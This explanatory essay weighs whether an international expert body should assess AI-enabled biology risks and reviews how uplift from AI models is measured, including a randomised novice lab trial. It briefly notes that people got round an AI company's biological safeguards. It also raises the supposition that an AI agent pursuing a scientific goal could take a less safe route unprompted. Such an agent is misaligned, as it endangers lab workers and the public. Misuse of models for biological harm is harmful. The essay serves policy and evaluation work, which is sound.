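# International expert bodies on the risks of AI-enabled biology: what they would need to do and what earlier bodies achieved

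## What an international body on AI and biology would study

AI-enabled biology is biological research in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system plans, designs, predicts or carries out part of the work. The best-known example, AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its building blocks. Its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, to predict how well variants of the virus would spread and whether they would escape immunity. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives that example and cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

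People build biological AI tools for medicine, farming and basic research. Some of these tools could also help someone who wants to cause harm, which is the main reason for proposing an international expert body.

### Dual-use research

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research as work done for peaceful and beneficial purposes whose knowledge, methods or products someone could deliberately misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. Read loosely, this definition covers much of modern biology, so the organization uses a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification.

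The same glossary distinguishes a hazard, which is anything with the potential to cause harm, from a risk, which also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Arguments about AI and biology often leave out likelihood and severity. A model that can design a toxin is a hazard, but how large a risk it poses depends on who has it, what else they have, and what obstacles they face.

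An expert body would also very often meet cases where people's purposes are hard to judge from outside. In September 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic reported that some people had used its models in ways that got round the built-in biological safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant any harm.

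### Two kinds of AI system

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separated large language models from biological design tools, and this became the usual way to divide the field.

A large language model, the general-purpose system behind a chatbot, can answer questions, explain procedures and help users work out what went wrong. The worry is that such models let more people do things that used to take training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written for governments, says that novices using these models can find relevant information and place it in context faster than with internet searches alone, and that some experts think this makes weapons development "somewhat easier".

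A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and outputs a molecule, a genome or a prediction about one. It is of little use to someone who does not know what to ask of it or what to do with the answer. The worry with these tools is that skilled people might use them to do things that nobody can do now. The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), which scientists, company staff and former officials from several countries signed, warned that such tools could make it possible, perhaps within a few years, to design pathogens more dangerous than those found in nature. The signatories want action, and other specialists doubt their forecast. Wheeler, in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a peer-reviewed survey from early 2025, found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen at all. She also noted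 that researchers had tested language models for misuse a good deal, with mixed results, but nobody had publicly reported a direct test of the design tools.

The division is getting harder to maintain. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, can operate specialist software for users who could not operate it alone. Sandbrink foresaw this combination in 2023 and thought it could both raise the ceiling of harm and make the new capability broadly accessible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records a meeting of more than 50 specialists in Washington in June 2025, where participants argued for judging whole working systems instead of single models. A body responsible for only one kind of system would miss what the two do together.

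### From an idea to an effect in the world

Roughly five stages separate a computer's output from any effect on a person. First, someone has an idea of what to make. They turn it into a design, which in modern biology is often a DNA or protein sequence. They obtain materials, such as made-to-order DNA, organisms and equipment. They do the laboratory work, which is mostly building the thing, testing it and trying again when it fails. Finally, someone uses the result, as a medicine in a clinical trial or as a weapon. The early stages look much the same whatever the purpose, so a barrier at a middle stage tends to slow honest researchers too.

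The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that AI tools help most with ideas and design, and somewhat with analysing results, but do not necessarily make physical production easier. The Congressional Research Service similarly noted in November 2026 that people still have to synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated design before they know whether it is useful.

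At the material stage, the important AI work is defensive, in software that checks DNA orders. Laboratory work is changing faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how language models can now use video and audio to help users troubleshoot at the bench. Autonomous laboratories run experiments with little or no human participation. A robot scientist called Adam was identifying the functions of yeast genes by 2010, but AI agents are only now beginning to connect with such equipment. Several of the specialists in Washington thought that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through repeated poor attempts and can't fully learn from written protocols, was still a real constraint. They also warned against assuming that today's bottlenecks will last. How much AI improves people's performance in a laboratory has to be measured, and those measurements need separate discussion.

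Expert findings in this area go out of date quickly. The National Academies stated in 2025 that no available tool could design a virus from scratch and that no known dataset was adequate to train one. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of talks on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons, reports that in August 2026 the Brazilian ambassador chairing the talks drew delegates' attention to recent reports of people using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A new virus may not be able to infect people or spread among them, and the National Academies had judged models especially poor at predicting transmissibility. Even so, a careful finding needed revising in less than a year and a half, so the findings of a body that reported every five years would be out of date for much of the time between reports.

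### Downstream effects

Downstream effects are the consequences, including benefits, of a research result or a model once other people can use it. If a study left out the benefits, every restriction would appear to have no downside. For example, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), from a privately funded group of former US policymakers, calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and treatments, and for tracing an attack to its source.

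The body would also study accidents. WHO's glossary defines an accident as an unintended occurrence that results in harm, such as an infection in a laboratory worker or contamination of the environment. The AIxBio Global Forum raised the possibility that an AI agent pursuing a scientific goal could take an unexpected route that makes an experiment less safe, without anyone intending it.

Deliberate misuse has a short history. Wheeler cites the religious commune that contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984, making 751 people ill, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Such incidents have mostly involved natural agents or fairly minor modifications of them. They show that some people will attempt attacks, but they provide almost no evidence of what a design tool would have added.

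Outsiders are most likely to overlook AI's effect on defences. Societies protect themselves by watching for outbreaks, keeping vaccines and drugs, and synthesis screening, in which suppliers of custom DNA or RNA check orders and the customers who place them before shipping anything. All three rely partly on recognising what is already known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned that current screening software might not detect some new AI-designed sequences, while the National Academies think AI could improve screening. A single advance may help attackers evade screening and help defenders improve it, so its net effect depends on which group uses it first.

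Weighing these effects against one another would be a large part of a body's work. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for analysing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, so the body could not simply adopt one.

### Safeguards

A safeguard, or "security solution", is a technical or organisational measure that makes misuse harder. Some safeguards apply to the AI system itself. For example, a chatbot can refuse certain requests, or a developer can offer managed access, which means giving a sensitive tool only to vetted applicants who accept its conditions. The main safeguard used by companies that supply materials is synthesis screening.

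Under a policy the White House issued in November 2026, anyone who receives US federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. The Congressional Research Service points out that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the people who develop the AI models. This makes some sense, because a design does no physical harm until someone makes it. But the rule does not cover buyers without federal funding, and it may not cover suppliers in other countries.

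The Federation of American Scientists also counts detection and emergency response among the layers of defence. These limit the damage from misuse but do not make misuse harder. Writers on biosecurity still usually group them with safeguards, and an expert body would need to study them too. BioWatch, a US programme meant to detect the release of biological agents in cities, repeatedly raised false alarms over microbes that occur there naturally, which undermined trust in it. Safeguards therefore need testing under ordinary conditions before anyone relies on them.

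### Four tasks for a body

The work divides into four tasks, and a body could take on all of them or only one.

It could monitor developments in AI-enabled biology. The National Academies recommend an "if-then" approach, in which experts decide beforehand which new datasets or capabilities would trigger a closer look. RAND, a US research organisation, already runs an observatory that grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk. The difficulty is keeping up with the field. One specialist at the Washington meeting complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

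The body could assess effects by following a capability through the later stages to see what difference it makes. This would require evidence from companies, laboratories and perhaps intelligence agencies, and the body could not publish some of that evidence. Participants in Washington wanted two channels for results, a public one for accountability and a protected one for sensitive details.

An international body could develop safeguards or test them. For example, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science has produced the Common Mechanism, open-source software that DNA suppliers can use to check orders. This work needs engineers and a steady budget, whereas a committee that writes reports can operate with only travel money. Combining the two roles is also awkward, because a body that has built a safeguard is poorly placed to judge whether it works.

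The body could also advise policymakers. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, held a meeting in August 2026 at which members of existing science boards compared their experiences. One lesson from the UN Secretary-General's board was that scientific advice has an impact only after someone has translated it for diplomats, in short briefs and informal conversations. Some advice of this kind already exists through WHO's technical advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences and dual-use research.

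### The Biological Weapons Convention

Any new body would work alongside the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The treaty effectively prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, transferring, stockpiling and using biological and toxin weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). AMPEID's treaty database entry, *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, explains that the ban covers biological agents "that have no peaceful purposes", so the same microbe may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. The treaty also gives members the right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful ends. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the treaty's small secretariat, counts 189 States Parties, the countries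 bound by the treaty. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

The BWC has no inspectors or other system for verifying that members comply. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Negotiators spent years on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, until the talks stopped in 2001. The BWC also has no standing scientific body, although its members were still negotiating over one in August 2026. CBW Events argues that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century in the way many people feared, and that the convention deserves a good part of the credit.

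### The kinds of body compared

Five kinds of body offer some lessons. The most similar to a BWC science board is the science board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning chemical weapons. According to UNIDIR, the board's 25 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The other kinds of body are less closely tied to any treaty. The last row of the table covers mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms.

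| Kind of body | Example | Who appoints it | Whom it advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty advisory board | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | The OPCW's Director-General, from people whom member states nominate | The Director-General and, through that office, the member states |
| Assessment panel | Expert panel of the International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations nominate its members | Governments |
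| Standards body | NIST | The US government, which runs it as a public agency | US agencies and industry, through standards and tests |
| Voluntary forum | AIxBio Global Forum | The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, convenes it | Governments, companies, universities and funders |
| Scientists' group | The researchers who warned in 2024 against creating mirror life | No outside authority; the scientists organised themselves | Other scientists, funders and governments |

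## The case for a separate international body, and the objections

Governments could ask a body they already have to study AI-enabled biology. People who want a separate one need five claims to hold:

1. The effects of AI-enabled biology cross borders.
2. National assessors see only part of the evidence.
3. No existing body has the remit, the access and the speed to do the work.
4. Shared findings would change what governments, laboratories and companies do.
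5. The gains would exceed the costs, which include delay, leaks and capture by interested parties.

The argument fails if any of these five claims is false. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three, so a proposal can look reasonable at every step and still be doubtful overall. In practice, some of the claims are much better supported than others.

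### Effects that cross borders

Infectious disease crosses borders. Covid-19 killed 9 million people or more, according to a background paper by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He wrote it for the Washington meeting that the Federation of American Scientists held in June 2025. AI models spread even more easily than viruses, since anyone who has the file can copy it. Chaudhry points out that one country may allow what another bans, and that models and experiments can move to where they are allowed. A government that restricts a model or a dataset on its own may gain little if people elsewhere can still get it.

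The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warned in a paper on biotechnology policy that risk may shift elsewhere if only one country or region adopts a standard. For instance, a company that finds a rule too expensive can train its model abroad.

Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make the broader case for treating biotechnology as a problem of global governance. They argue that these technologies are inherently dual-use and prone to unintended consequences, and that the dangers could become unprecedented as more people acquire the technologies. If access does spread this way, each government's rules will cover a shrinking share of the risky work.

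Some harm stays local. The salad-bar poisonings of 1984 affected one part of Oregon, and a laboratory infection may go no further than the person who caught it. The claim that the risks cross borders is strongest for contagious agents and for AI models. Even there, it shows only that countries need to cooperate, which they could do without a standing body by passing their own rules and aligning them afterwards.

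### National rules first

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, took roughly that view in August 2024. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, he thought it was up to the United States and other leading countries to set up their own governance systems, with the eventual aim of harmonising them internationally.

His centre's advice to Congress shows why someone might prefer this order. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, an April 2025 briefing from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposes standards for evaluating AI models and a process for deciding which sensitive biological datasets need managed access. It also recommends extending federal oversight of dual-use research to private companies and to work done entirely on computers. Most of these steps require a legislature or a federal agency.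 An expert panel in Geneva can't extend US oversight to a US company, and waiting for worldwide agreement could delay national action for a very long time.

Inglesby's order therefore makes sense for rules but less sense for measurement. Two countries might each write rules that apply once a model gives users "significant uplift", meaning that people do much better with the model than with the other resources they would have had. If they measure uplift with different tests, their rules will apply to different models, and harmonising the rules later will mean reopening both sets. According to the same briefing, no government guidance exists on which risks matter most to test for. Agreeing on tests is easier before each country has written its own into law.

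Scientific journals have already run into this problem. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting at which publishers and editors compared how they handle papers that someone could misuse. They face differing definitions of dual-use research, and authors can take a paper to another outlet. Many journals had built their own procedures years earlier, but the participants still wanted more harmonised assessment.

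Axios also reported a different concern from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who thought that people needed to understand what biological AI models can do before anyone regulated them. That is an objection to early regulation, but also a reason to want good assessment soon, whoever provides it.

### What national assessors can see

Participants in the Washington meeting thought that evidence was the main constraint on reducing risk. They said that many agencies, jurisdictions and companies share responsibility for the field, and that much of the innovation happens outside government. Chaudhry's paper gives the example of the US, where the departments of defence, health and homeland security have overlapping responsibilities and it is unclear whether an AI system that designs DNA should count as a munition, a software product or a public-health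 matter. Officials may therefore not see all of their own country's evidence, let alone other countries' evidence.

Biological variation is another reason to pool results across countries. The Federation of American Scientists notes that biological data vary with geography and environment, which makes it hard to measure how much AI improves people's work. A trial in one country's laboratories may therefore be a poor guide to results in another's.

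Some pooling has begun. In February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, RAND and NTI brought together policymakers, AI developers and biosecurity specialists to discuss the role of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* lists closing knowledge gaps as one purpose of the steps the participants identified. They came from advanced industrial economies, so their combined view still left out much of the world.

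The claim that national assessors see only part of the evidence is therefore well supported, but an international body might see even less. A national agency can obtain security clearances for its staff, sign contracts with companies and, in some countries, demand documents. An international panel usually gets only what governments and companies choose to give it.

After the Washington meeting, the Federation listed five national policy options, including a rapid US programme for measuring uplift, money from Congress for longer-term research, and better coordination between federal agencies. None of them would create a new international body. The Federation was writing mainly for US policymakers, so the omission is only weak evidence that its experts would oppose one. Supporters of a new body can't count the workshop as an endorsement either, but they can fairly cite its diagnosis that testing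 has fallen behind the models.

### Rival states and shared evidence

Governments have good reasons to keep evidence from their rivals. The Johns Hopkins briefing recommends controlling sensitive US datasets so that adversaries can't use them to create pathogens. Chaudhry warns that if states believe others are developing AI-optimised biological weapons, or even defences, they may start an arms race. An intelligence agency that found evidence of such a programme would also want to protect its source. On this view, governments would give an international body only the evidence they didn't think worth keeping secret.

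The reply is that experts from rival countries are already talking. INHR and CNAS, two policy organisations that run an unofficial three-sided dialogue, convened a working group on AI and biology in May 2024 (INHR/CNAS, 2025). During 2025 the group met experts at the BWC in Geneva and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. NTI has launched a separate working group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to improve tests of AI systems' biological capabilities. Its experts come from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

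Participants in Washington also favoured such contacts. They distinguished "Track 2" talks, which involve only non-officials, from "Track 1.5" talks, which officials join informally. Several thought that both could advance safety while formal diplomacy moved slowly, but they did not support this view with a worked case.

None of these contacts shows that a government would hand over secret findings. The members of the INHR/CNAS group take part as individuals, and its published recommendations do not necessarily reflect all of their views. NTI's group with Concordia AI is about how to test, and methods are much easier to share than results. NTI also helped commission a YouGov poll in which 85 per cent of registered US voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks, but voters can say this in a poll without having to give anything up.

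So the objection is strong against a body that would depend on national secrets, but fairly weak against one that began with common test methods. Such a body would still be useful, because without common methods nobody can compare the results that governments do publish.

### The claim that no existing body does this

NTI made this claim when it began planning its forum. After gathering specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning and security policy on 11 January 2024, it announced that there was "currently no international body that can coordinate global engagement" on AI and biology. It described existing efforts as important but fragmented, and said no body brought them together comprehensively. The forum would develop a shared understanding of the risks, establish good practice for testing models and building guardrails, and work towards global norms. NTI had an interest in finding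 a gap because it was about to found an organisation to fill it, but the claim may still be right.

As of late 2026, the part about coordination is out of date, largely because of NTI's own work. Its AIxBio Global Forum now brings together experts from different countries. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, though that panel covers much more than biology.

The argument about fragmentation still looks right. *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, a German Marshall Fund essay from about September 2026, describes institutions that developed over half a century with different aims and members. It argues that this fragmentation may become a growing obstacle as AI and biotechnology advance. It proposes bringing technical experts into existing diplomatic and security processes, as a complement to current frameworks.

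Many people would find that more sensible than founding another organisation. *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts at least 20 international institutions whose mandates touch on the misuse of biotechnology. Fourteen of them date from before 2000. A new one could compete with them for money, staff and the attention of the same few diplomats.

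The count can also support the opposite conclusion, since 20 mandates have evidently not closed the gaps. Mandates are easy to write, so these institutions should be judged by whether any one of them has the remit, access and speed together. The World Health Organization is the obvious one to check.

### The World Health Organization as a test

WHO issued its framework for the responsible use of the life sciences in September 2022. It is guidance for governments and others to adapt to their circumstances, and WHO's chief scientist called it a "starting point". It covers laboratory biosafety (preventing accidental infections and releases), laboratory biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) and the oversight of dual-use research. WHO supplies a method for putting the framework into practice and separate checklists for seven audiences, including governments, funders, journal editors and private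 companies. It also provides seven scenarios, on subjects such as DNA synthesis and gene therapy, and three case studies, including one on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

None of the scenarios is specifically about AI, which is unsurprising because the expert working groups behind the framework met in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

WHO has since added some material on AI. The Guardian Nigeria's *WHO updates guidelines to safeguard labs* reports that new laboratory biosecurity guidance in 2024 covered it. WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, on a trial of the framework in Uganda, opens with the convergence of AI and the life sciences. Participants at the 2025 meeting with publishers discussed AI as one of the things that make dual-use research harder to assess. The InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*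 describes the course as covering the misuse of biological research and emerging technologies. But WHO's February 2026 questions and answers on using the framework named the pace of science as a key challenge and did not mention AI.

WHO's technical advisory group on dual-use research, which first met in January 2024, is the body closest to the one that supporters want. Madad and Lentzos, who both belonged to the group, explain in *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (2024) that WHO set it up to support the framework. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* sets out the group's terms. WHO appoints 20 members, who serve for two years in a personal capacity. They advise WHO on monitoring and reducing biological risks, identify gaps and priorities, and comment on WHO's own project on responsible research. If WHO asks, they also advise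 on a reporting system.

The group's terms of reference cover "advances in the life sciences and related technologies", so it could study AI-enabled biology without an amendment. WHO also included AI among the kinds of expertise it sought for the group. The members include the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, Anita Cicero from Inglesby's centre and a scientist from the UK's defence laboratory, but none of the members WHO lists works at an AI company.

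Access is a bigger problem, because the published terms give the group no right to see a company's test results or a government's intelligence. The group also advises WHO, which then decides what to tell governments.

The group works reasonably fast for a committee, but slowly compared with AI development. It met four times in 2024 and again in January 2025, and the report of the January meeting came out almost four months later, in May. A year after that, WHO's page still listed no report of a later meeting, although the group had contributed to the questions and answers of February 2026. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson says that developers update AI models within weeks, while diplomatic cycles take years. Even with a wait of only four months for a meeting report, developers may have replaced the version of a model that the members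 discussed.

WHO also has a second group with an overlapping remit, so duplication already exists within a single organisation. The *Terms of Reference for the Technical Advisory Group on Health Security Interface* (2025) describes a body, dating from 2019, that advises on threats to health, including biological ones, and on sharing information with military medical staff and others.

That claim holds, because no body examined here combines remit, access and speed. But it does not show that governments need a *separate* body, since WHO could recruit AI specialists, negotiate agreements with companies and publish faster. Nelson instead wants the BWC's members to create their proposed science mechanism and make AI and the life sciences its first broad theme. A separate body is better only if reforming the existing ones would take longer or give them less access, and nobody can settle that in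 general terms.

### Whether anyone would act on the findings

Sceptics say that governments ignore bodies without powers. WHO's experience gives this view some support. Many journal editors and publishers have voluntarily begun to assess papers for dual-use risks, but WHO acknowledges that they do so inconsistently.

In February 2026 a group of organisations and academics wrote to WHO's member states about the talks, part of the new Pandemic Agreement, on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. In their letter, IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026), they complained that negotiators were paying too little attention to biosecurity while AI and synthetic biology outpaced existing safeguards. The signatories were campaigning to change the text, so their account is partisan. But if they are even roughly right, more than three years of WHO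 guidance had not secured biosecurity a proper place in WHO's own negotiations.

The best reply is that an advisory body can rely on others to enforce its advice. The US applies its rules on synthesis screening, which the Federation of American Scientists cites, through conditions on federal research money. A laboratory that might ignore a recommendation is unlikely to ignore the terms of its grant. An international body could work the same way if funders, regulators or large customers agreed in advance to use its findings.

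There also seems to be some demand for findings. The Johns Hopkins briefing notes that all the major frontier AI companies have stressed the risk that future systems could contribute to biological and other weapons. If those companies lack official guidance on what to test for, a credible international list would be useful to them. The complaint in Washington about out-of-date studies also suggests that policymakers use evidence, even when it is old.

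Shared findings could therefore plausibly change behaviour in particular cases, though this is far from a general rule. A finding has a good chance of doing so when it reaches someone with a decision to make and the authority to make it, but little chance if it is addressed to no one in particular.

### Whether the gains exceed the costs

The benefits of a separate body are uncertain because the size of the risk is uncertain. The Johns Hopkins briefing called present risks low in April 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists described many of the most serious pathways to harm as speculative. Few trials have yet tested how much AI helps people in the laboratory. For now, a body would be a kind of insurance. It would cost very little to run compared with the cost of a pandemic, so the main question is whether it could do damage.

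If the body had to approve research or models, it could delay useful medicine. An advisory body would not do that directly, but governments might still use its unfinished report as a reason to put off their own rules. Inglesby's approach would avoid this. Giving the body more power would make it harder to ignore but would also make its delays more harmful.

Leaks present a similar trade-off. A file showing which models fail which safety tests would create an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information reaches people who could misuse it. The protected channel that participants in Washington wanted would reduce this risk, though each additional reader would increase it. A body that used only published work would have almost nothing to leak, but it would lack the access that was supposed to distinguish it from existing bodies.

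Capture is harder to guard against, because the people with the best evidence tend to have the most at stake. Companies can choose which results to show, and governments can choose whom to nominate. *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology* describes a school of thought which holds that people use fears about biotechnology to advance interests they already had. The essay treats this explanation as incomplete, but it is still a useful warning about advocates as well as companies. The Future of Life Institute, for example, funded the Washington meeting and supplied one of its background papers.

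WHO's rules offer a partial model. Members of its advisory group must declare their interests and may not take instructions from any government. However, WHO can end a member's appointment at any time if it decides that its own interest requires this, so the rules protect the group much better from outside pressure than from WHO itself.

### Which premises hold

There is good evidence that the most serious effects cross borders and that national assessors have only part of the relevant information. As of late 2026, no existing body examined here combines the necessary remit, access and speed, but that is about as good a reason to strengthen WHO or the BWC as to found a new body.

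The claims about influence and net benefit are most plausible for an advisory body that starts with common test methods, publishes within weeks, and has advance commitments from funders or regulators to use its findings, and least plausible for one that cannot begin until rival governments share secrets.

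## Assessing downstream effects: from what a model can do to harm in the world

An advisory body that starts with common test methods has to decide what its tests should measure. Writers on AI and biology often confuse three quantities. Capability is what a model can do, usually expressed as a test score. Uplift is how much the model improves people's performance. The third is the change in risk once people can use the model.

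The first two can be far apart, as they are on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments developed by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, reports that leading virologists averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, while novices using language models scored 28 per cent. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Relying only on the models' own scores would greatly overestimate what a beginner can do with their help.

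Getting from uplift to risk takes more steps. For deliberate misuse, a rough formula is:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a successful attempt

Uplift studies cover part of the middle term. A model could also raise the first term by encouraging someone to try, while vaccines and early warning reduce the last term. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path with technical, operational and motivational barriers. She says testing the risk from end to end is really hard, so her team and others rely on "snapshots" of particular steps. Each method below gives a different kind of snapshot.

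### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Its great advantage is that an evaluator can run it in the short time available before a model's release. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

Benchmarks were useful for ruling out danger when models did worse than biologists on biology questions, because a company could argue that such a model was unlikely to help a novice much. But in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A score that high can't rule out danger, but it doesn't establish it either, because keeping cells alive takes different skills from answering questions about them.

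In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave benchmark questions to people. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This is strong evidence of uplift, but only for work that people can do at a computer.

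Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to laboratory work. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics, hid what the laboratory had done next, and asked five AI agents to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models available that September, met 40.8 and 40.5 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Gamow Labs, which made the test, ran each agent only once per task. It also marked answers against the laboratory's actual decision, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative.

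OpenAI has a similar complaint about older tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks using raw experimental data, on the grounds that charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. ("Wet-lab" means work with physical samples.)

Computer-based tests can also understate what a model can do. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a language model write programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three runs in a real laboratory worked, a higher success rate than in simulation, though three runs are very few. The researchers think this is because in the real laboratory they kept returning error messages to the model until the program ran, while in simulation the model did not always check its own work. Because the robot did the handling, a user's lack of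 manual skill would not have mattered much, at least for this task.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on uplift in laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including YouTube. The other 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

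Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff trained them in safety but not in the techniques, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent of that group), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters, more than doubling it, or having any effect in between.

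The range is this wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes completing all the core tasks as the trial's most demanding measure. If two more people in the language-model group had completed them, that group would have finished ahead of the internet group.

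People with the models did better on most of the partial measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for novices with these models.

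That is far below the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks. The two figures measure different things, and a policymaker who had seen only the larger one would greatly overestimate what novices could do in a laboratory.

The trial may understate what a real attacker could do. Forty per cent of the language-model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and participants could not study outside the sessions, as a determined attacker would. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that more use alone would have been enough.

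The trial may also overstate the risk. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory whose inventory included the right materials. They did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, and did not have to combine the results into one working project. The trial did not cover obtaining supplies or setting up a laboratory, two stages where an attacker might get caught.

Two funders had seats on the trial's advisory board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before they began. This arrangement is reasonable, but an international body would want trials that did not depend on industry money.

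### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Some people take the trial to show that biology depends on tacit knowledge that no chatbot can supply. Others conclude that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. The difference matters because better models would remove the second obstacle but perhaps not the first.

Olvera argues for the first reading in *Tacit Knowledge*. She says that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, but that biologists learn to carry them out by working next to someone experienced and failing repeatedly. Even learning to move small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts.

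Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They think a beginner can learn basic handling in weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They work for SecureBio, which has an interest in people taking the threat seriously, but their distinction is a good one and fits the trial's results. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find much harder, but few people in either group managed the later tasks.

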